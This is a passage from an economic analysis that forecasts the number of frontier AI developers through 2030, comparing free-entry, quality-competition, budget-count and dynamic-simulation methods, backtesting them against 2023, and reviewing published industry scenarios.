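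Supporters reply that a leading company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. Fortune (2026) explains that this is why the leaders want government-backed rules that bind every company at the same time. Investors do not see government limits as a benefit to the developers either. During the June dispute over official control of the release of advanced models, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that it was "hugely bearish" for the developers (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

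How a slowdown would affect the market depends on its design, not on whether the motive behind it is sincere. If every developer stops training for a year, a follower six months behind will still be about six months behind afterward. If the rule instead caps capability, only the leaders have to stop, and the follower catches up within six months.

A slowdown agreement that limits spending leads to more firms unless it also keeps newcomers out. In the earlier example of Sutton's theory, three firms share a $100 billion market, and each spends $7.4 billion on quality and makes $3.7 billion in profit. If an agreement halves that spending, each firm's profit doubles to $7.4 billion, which is what the critics suspect the firms want. But the higher profits attract newcomers. With five firms, each would have $4 billion left after running costs, enough to cover the $3.7 billion that the agreement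 allows them to spend on quality.

The critics' best point is therefore that safety rules could keep new firms out. Luis Garicano, an economist also quoted by The Executive Brief, fears that leading companies will use safety to get open-weight models banned, and that only "trusted developers" will then be allowed to operate. In the example, a licence that costs $2 billion a year to keep would limit the market to four firms, since a fifth could no longer cover its costs. Safety may still justify that cost, but the licence would reduce competition even if everyone who proposed it was sincere.

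An agreement may also fail to hold. Lawfare notes that each participant would have a huge incentive to defect and gain market power while the others waited, and that defection would be technically difficult to detect. Chinese developers outside the agreement would gain the same advantage without breaking any promise. If the agreement held and halved each firm's annual losses without changing the prize, the average war of attrition in the first example would last twenty years instead of ten. Weaker developers with impatient investors would benefit most from that.

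## How can the number of frontier developers be forecast?

Three simple methods, given the same late-2026 values for costs and revenue, put the number of frontier developers in 2030 at two, three and four. Each estimate could be off by one or two, mainly because nobody knows how fast costs will grow or how much buyers will pay for better models. A fourth method, simulation, suits the problem better but needs inputs that nobody has.

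### Why the count needs a time lag

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a forecaster allows them to be. In Korinek and Vipra's November 2024 ranking, there is one frontier developer if no lag is allowed, two if the limit is four months, and four if it is six months.

Defining frontier developers by a fixed level of capability, such as the original GPT-4's, does not work for forecasting their number. The number of developers that reach that level keeps rising as it gets cheaper to reach, even if only one firm is left selling the best models.

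Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found the same contrast in its forecasts of model numbers. The median forecast for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations rises from zero at the end of 2024 to 24 at the end of 2026 and 81 at the end of 2028. The median forecast for models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at 14 to 16 a year.

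The window also determines F. If a developer level with the leader needs $19.4 billion a year, one three months behind needs about 48 per cent of that, or $9.3 billion, and one six months behind needs 23 per cent, or $4.5 billion.

The forecast below counts developers roughly level with the leader. There are probably three now, since Cotra (2026) wrote in June in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other.

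### Four methods

The crudest method is to project F to some future year and count the companies that could pay it. This ignores whether they would find it worthwhile. For example, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that Meta plans capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, at least six times F. But Matsuoka already calls Meta and xAI "former AI labs". Meta is setting up a business to rent out computing capacity, and xAI has leased its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

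The free-entry formula, N = √(S/F), gives the number of firms that could earn back their costs, taking the fixed cost F as given. In the quality-competition formula, N + 1/N = 2 + β/2, firms choose their own spending, so N depends only on β, which measures how expensive it is to make a model more valuable to buyers.

Simulation follows individual firms from year to year as they enter, invest and leave.

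| Method | Assumes | Needs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget count | Every company that can pay will try, and succeed | F and company budgets | Profit, skill and willingness |
| Free entry | Firms are identical and F does not depend on S | S and F | Spending races and the market's history |
| Quality competition | Identical firms choose how much to spend | β | Imitation, and limits on what investors will fund |
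| Simulation | Firms look ahead and predict each other's plans correctly | All of the above, plus entry costs, sale values and the odds that research succeeds | Mistaken beliefs, unless the model adds them |

### One pass of a simulation

Ericson and Pakes (1995) introduced the standard framework for such simulations in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*. Its main advantage is that it accounts for history. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that an industry's structure results from years or decades of decisions, and that static entry models cannot represent a rush of entry followed by a shake-out.

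Suppose one pass covers a year. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) is the basis for the order of events below, and the choice of investment is added from Ericson and Pakes. All the numbers except the market size are invented.

1. Chance determines how last year's research turned out and how much the market grew. Say S is now $140 billion, two developers have models of quality 1, and a third has a model of quality 0.8.
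2. The developers sell access to their models. In the Cournot model with quality, the two leaders take 38 per cent of sales each and the third takes 23 per cent. After running costs, each leader has $20.7 billion left and the third developer has $7.5 billion.
3. A potential entrant compares the cost of entry with what it would be worth as a fourth firm. If entry costs $30 billion and a fourth firm would be worth $12 billion, it stays out.
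4. Each developer decides whether to stay and how much to invest. The third could sell its staff and models for $20 billion. If it stays, it has to invest $15 billion for a 40 per cent chance of catching up. Next year it would be worth $80 billion if it caught up and $10 billion if it didn't, or $38 billion on average. At a 10 per cent discount rate that is $34.5 billion today, or $19.5 billion after the investment, so the developer sells.
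5. The program carries the remaining firms and their investments into the next year, and returns to the first step.

If the third developer had had a 45 per cent chance of catching up, staying would have been worth $22.7 billion and it would have remained in the market. Going through the calculation four times takes the forecast to 2030. Running the simulation thousands of times with different random outcomes then gives a probability for each number of firms, which none of the other methods can do.

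The difficult part is finding the $80 billion and the $10 billion. What a developer will be worth next year depends on what it and its rivals will do in every later year. The program has to solve an equation of this form for every firm:

V(x) = π(x) + max{φ, max over a of [−a + δ × expected V(x′)]}

Here x is the present state of the market (its size and each developer's quality), x′ is next year's state, and V is the firm's value. The firm earns a profit of π before investment, invests a, and could sell itself for φ. A dollar received next year is worth δ today. The program starts with a guess of V for every possible state, works out each firm's best decisions, recalculates V, and repeats until neither V nor the decisions change. The result is a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's plan depends only on the present state and is its best reply to the other firms' plans.

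The number of states grows very quickly as firms are added. If each firm can be at one of 20 quality levels or out of the market, three firms have 9,261 possible combinations and six have about 86 million.

The same inputs can also lead to more than one equilibrium. If two developers would lose money when both stay, but either could profit alone, either might be the one to leave. Abbring and colleagues prove that their model has essentially one outcome, and they can compute an example in 10.2 seconds. They get these results by allowing at most two firms, letting them decide whether to continue but not how much to invest, and considering only equilibria in which a firm never leaves before one with worse technology. Frontier AI fits none of these conditions very well. It has three leading developers, and investment is their main decision. Google could also outlast a developer with better models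 because its search profits can cover losses.

Data are another obstacle. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) notes that the usual way of estimating demand severely limits economists' ability to separate endogenous sunk costs from ordinary fixed costs in such models. For AI, that distinction determines whether the free-entry or the quality-competition formula applies, so a simulation would have to assume which kind of cost developers face, which is one of the main questions.

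Ericson and Pakes proved that an industry in their model eventually spends a predictable share of its time in each possible structure, wherever it started. This result is little help in forecasting to 2030, because the starting point probably still matters after four passes.

### The inputs

The table gives a central value for each input and, where possible, a range.

| Symbol | Meaning | Best value, late 2026 | Reliability | Used by |
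|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Yearly revenue of all developers | $140 billion (130 to 150) | Good, except for Google | Free entry, simulation |
| F | Yearly cost of staying level with the leader | $19.4 billion (9.7 to 36) | Fair; mostly one company's accounts | Budget count, free entry, simulation |
| B | What a company could spend on AI each year | Over $100 billion for the richest | Good for profits, poor for willingness | Budget count |
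| G | Yearly growth factor of S to 2030 | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.2) | Poor | Budget count, free entry, simulation |
| H | Yearly growth factor of F to 2030 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.4) | Poor | Budget count, free entry, simulation |
| m | Share of revenue left after running costs | 80 per cent at Anthropic | Fair for one firm | Budget count, and free entry without Cournot pricing |
| β | Cost exponent | 4 (2.1 to 6.5) | Very poor | Quality competition, simulation |
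| c − a | How much faster imitation shrinks a lead than the research loop enlarges it | About 0.6 a year in 2023 and 2024 | Very poor | Simulation |

S is the most reliable of these. In August, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) repeated a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. The accounts later showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised.

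The growth rate of S is much less certain. S grew four- to sixfold in the past year, but even at fourfold a year it would reach $36 trillion in 2030, more than a third of the $100 trillion world economy that Korinek and Vipra cite. Growth therefore has to slow, but nobody knows when. The low value of 1.5 matches the increase in AI spending per employee that firms planned in the Atlanta Fed's survey. The high value comes from a Goldman Sachs projection, cited by Matsuoka, that token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year. Revenue would grow that fast only if the average price per token held steady. The central value is roughly midway between the low and high values.

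The central case bases the growth of F on the cost of a frontier training run. Matsuoka expects the computing used in a run to grow 2.5-fold a year while the hardware cost of each operation falls by 25 per cent a year. The cost of a run then grows by 2.5 × 0.75, or about 1.9-fold, a year, from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030. If memory chips stay scarce and hardware gets only 10 per cent cheaper each year, the 2030 figure is $38 billion. The central case uses the $18 billion estimate and applies its twelvefold rise to all of F, which assumes that spending on experiments and staff grows as fast as spending on final runs.

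The high value for H, 2.4, is the long-run trend in training costs since 2016. It isn't extreme, since *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, also cites growth of 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The low value is based on the assumption that F grows only as fast as revenue does in the slow case.

The value of β is close to a guess. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* does not supply a better one, because it assumes a monopoly and leaves competition to future work.

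### A forecast to 2030

In the central case, S grows to about $1,470 billion by 2030 and F grows to $233 billion. S/F falls slightly, from 7.2 to 6.3, and N in the free-entry formula falls from 2.7 to 2.5. The market can support two developers in both years.

The quality-competition formula gives 3.7, or three whole firms, in both years, because it doesn't depend on market size.

The budget count falls from seven in 2026 to four in 2030. In 2026 Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could each pay $19.4 billion, and so could some Chinese companies whose budgets are unknown. For 2030, suppose that profits at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon grow 15 per cent a year from their 2024 level. Google would then earn $259 billion a year and Meta about $160 billion. Microsoft earned about as much as Google in 2024, and Amazon about as much as Meta. Suppose also that Anthropic's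 and OpenAI's revenues grow as fast as S and that each keeps 80 per cent of its revenue after running costs. Anthropic would then have $571 billion and OpenAI $336 billion. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI could each pay $233 billion, but Meta, Amazon and SpaceX would have to borrow heavily to do so.

The next table varies one input at a time. It shows unrounded values of N for the two formulas, low input first.

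| Input varied | Budget count | Free entry | Quality competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | 4 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| S today, $130 billion or $150 billion | 4 or 4 | 2.4 or 2.6 | 3.7 |
| F today, $9.7 billion or $36 billion | 6 or 1 | 3.6 or 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Growth of S, 1.5 or 2.2 a year | 3 or 4 | 1.7 or 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Growth of F, 1.5 or 2.4 a year | 6 or 0 | 3.9 or 1.5 | 3.7 |
| β, 2.1 or 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.7 or 5.1 |

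The first two methods depend most on the growth of F. The third depends only on β, and plausible values of β give forecasts of anywhere from two to five firms. Better figures for Google's AI revenue would barely change any of the forecasts.

The budget count of zero is wrong as a forecast, since some developer will have the best model in 2030. The zero means that F could not grow 2.4-fold a year for four years unless revenue grew faster than in the central case. This method treats costs and budgets as separate, although they depend on each other.

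The pricing assumption and the time lag aren't in the table, but they matter as much as any of the inputs. If developers could keep 80 per cent of revenue after running costs however many there were, N would be 0.8 × 6.3, or five firms, instead of two. With a six-month lag, F in 2030 is about $54 billion and the free-entry formula gives five firms. This is an upper limit, because followers cannot charge as much as the leader.

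### Why only the square root of S/F counts

In the Cournot model, each new firm takes sales from the others and lowers their margins, so S/F must quadruple for the number of firms to double. A third developer needs S/F to be at least 9, so S would have to be 25 per cent larger than today.

Errors in S or F therefore cause smaller errors in N. The highest estimate of F is almost four times the lowest, but the resulting values of N differ by less than a factor of two. N also stays the same if S and F grow at the same rate. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects the industry's computing capacity to grow about threefold a year and reach 300 gigawatts in 2029, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt. That would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, several times the central forecast for S in 2029.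 But if S and F both tripled every year, N would still be 2.7.

The square root follows from Cournot pricing, though. If margins stay the same when firms enter, the number of firms, N, is proportional to S/F, so a fourfold error in F becomes a fourfold error in N.

### What would the methods have predicted in 2023?

A forecaster in 2023 would have started from a market of about $3 billion, the estimate of generative AI spending that Korinek and Vipra cite. Even F was hard to estimate. The usual figure for GPT-4's final training run is $100 million, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses an estimate of $41 million. If the true figure was $100 million, and the final run made up a tenth of the total, as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, F was about $1 billion.

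With costs growing 3.1-fold a year, F would have been about $30 billion in 2026. A bold forecaster could have estimated revenue from bank and consultancy projections, cited by Korinek and Vipra, that AI might underpin 7 to 10 per cent of the world economy within a decade. Even if developers received the full 7 per cent as revenue, the market would have grown about 2.2-fold a year and reached $31 billion in 2026. With these values, the free-entry formula gives one firm.

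S actually grew to $140 billion and F to $19.4 billion. The forecast of S/F would have been too low by a factor of seven, but because the formula takes the square root of S/F, its estimate of the number of firms would have been too low by a factor of 2.7. With the true values, the formula gives two firms, while three were within a few months of each other in 2026.

| Method | Forecast for 2026 | Main error |
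|---|---|---|
| Budget count, F = $30 billion | 5 | Wrong companies |
| Free entry, growth expected at the time | 1 | Revenue growth far too low |
| Free entry, actual growth | 2 | Price competition probably too tough |
| Quality competition, β = 2.3 | 2 | β not known until later |
| Actual number within a few months of the leader | 3 | |

The budget count seems fairly accurate as a total, but it includes mostly the wrong companies. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft each had a 2023 operating profit of more than $30 billion. Of these, only Google was one of the three leading developers in 2026. The method would have left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which raised most of their money from investors who expected growth.

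Nobody could have estimated β in 2023. The value in the table uses the price premium for capability in January 2025, the earliest date in Zhu's price data. The formula also gives a constant number of firms if β is constant, so it could not have predicted that the leading group would grow from one developer in 2023 to four in late 2024.

Forecasts of training costs from that period have a mixed record. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recalls that in April 2024 Amodei expected a single run to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. If Matsuoka's figure of $1.5 billion for 2026 is right, that forecast was three to seven times too high. Amodei's range was a much better forecast of F, since Anthropic was spending about $13 billion a year on research computing in the first half of 2026. The same paper calls DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train, a "structural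 refutation" of the high-cost view. But R1 matched a model that OpenAI had already released, so it provides evidence about the cost of catching up but little about the cost of leading.

Kumar and Manning also tested their model against past years. Its 90 per cent intervals contained every count of models from 2020 to 2023. This is weaker support than it seems, because the data used to fit the model, from 2017 to 2023, included those years, and the intervals are wide. For 2021, the interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest ran from 5 to 34, and the true number was 19.

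Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2026, with a range of 12 to 38. This may turn out too high, because Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kumar and Manning also assume that 40 per cent of all AI computing goes to training released models, which looks high compared with OpenAI's figures for 2024.

Their forecast of a steady 14 to 16 models a year implies three to five developers if each frontier developer releases three to five such models a year. This estimate is partly circular, because one of the forecast's inputs is the largest run's share of all training computing, which they treat as a measure of concentration. If that share is 50 per cent, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a share of 5 per cent allows up to twenty. They weighted their forecast towards smaller shares because they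 expected more developers to join. They gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers, although Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft a year earlier.

Two qualitative forecasts from 2023 are easier to judge. Vipra and Korinek expected a tendency towards natural monopoly. The French developer Mistral wrote in a leaked memo, quoted in tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation*, that "an oligopoly is shaping up". Mistral's forecast has been more accurate so far, although the company had an interest in persuading investors that it would have a place in the oligopoly.

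### Published forecasts and scenarios

Most writers on the future of this market describe scenarios without giving a number of developers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios, based on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. These two factors correspond roughly to the toughness of price competition and to F, so the entry models can be used to estimate the number of developers in each scenario. The last column is inferred from those models, using the central values for 2030 in the scenarios where capital needs are high.

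| Gahntz's scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Number of developers the entry models imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many, with thin margins |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | One or two |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general uses | Low | Several in each niche |
| Big AI | No | High | Up to five |

Gahntz thinks only Big AI justifies the very high valuations of the frontier developers. Gahntz's Brent Crude AI scenario is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. In it, a few very large companies sell a nearly identical product, as oil companies do. Oil companies avoid ruinous price wars partly because each can pump only a limited amount. Without a similar limit, such as a lasting shortage of chips, price competition would leave AI developers unable to pay for training.

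Matsuoka does give probabilities, but for the fate of the whole industry.

| Matsuoka's scenario | Probability (per cent) | What happens to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlord oligopoly | 25 | Owners of older chips set low prices; closed developers rent capacity |
| Commoditization crash | 25 | A major developer needs new capital or merges |
| Jevons absorption | 20 | Demand absorbs all the new capacity; closed developers keep a premium |
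| System-layer re-differentiation | 18 | Profit moves to the software and data around the models |
| Geopolitical bifurcation | 12 | Western and Chinese markets separate |

The probabilities are judgements, and Matsuoka reports how they have changed. The probability of a crash started at 15 per cent, rose to 30 over several revisions and fell to 25 after outside reviewers objected that a few weeks of evidence was not enough. The "oligopoly" in the first row consists of companies that own computing capacity, such as Meta and xAI, so its size is not a count of frontier developers.

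Matsuoka's cost forecast is more useful. In it, the cost of a frontier training run rises to $18 billion or $38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reproducing the previous frontier's capability falls towards $5 million. The ratio between the two grows from about 40 to several thousand. On these figures, almost any company could sell the previous generation's capability in 2030, but very few could sell the latest. The forecast for frontier runs depends heavily on computing growth slowing to 2.5-fold a year. If computing grew fourfold a year, near the low end of the historical range that Kumar and Manning cite, a frontier run in 2030 would cost about $120 billion.

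*Dream machine* (2026) argues that the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will have broken down by 2031. It predicts pressure from open-weight models, government-funded national models and models trained only on licensed data, and says there is a real chance that the leading company will be one most readers have never heard of. The backward test partly supports this last idea, because a 2023 budget count would have left out the two largest sellers of 2026. But the book's author admits being unable to predict the timing, and buyers would have to value licensed data highly to choose a less capable model for it.

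Amodei gave the clearest number in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would have "three, maybe four" players, like cloud computing. He reasoned that entry is expensive, and that someone with $100 billion to invest would also be betting on matching the incumbents' skills and would lower everyone's margins by entering. Amodei runs Anthropic and was looking for investors at the time, so he had reason to describe a market with room for the company and healthy profits.

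He called the outcome a Cournot equilibrium, but his example doesn't fit one. The model in his example costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, a margin of 75 per cent. With three equal firms the Cournot margin is 33 per cent, which would leave $1.3 billion of the $4 billion to cover the $1 billion of training. The high margin has to come from Claude, GPT and Gemini being good at different things, which was the other part of his argument.

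Patel objected that the three leading companies were not making money, and that a developer that stopped training would keep its margins for only about two months. Amodei replied that each model is profitable by itself, and that companies lose money because they are already spending $10 billion on the next one. He expects spending on training to level off eventually. But if F levelled off at $200 billion while S grew to $5 trillion, the free-entry formula would give five firms. The number would stay at three or four only if developers kept raising their research spending along with their revenue, as in Sutton's theory, and β stayed between about 2.7 and 6.4.

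A developer that misjudges growth could fail long before the market settles. In the same interview, Amodei said Anthropic was spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). He also accepted one argument against his forecast, which is that if AI models become able to build other AI models, that ability could spread through the economy and remove the barriers to entry in AI and most other industries.
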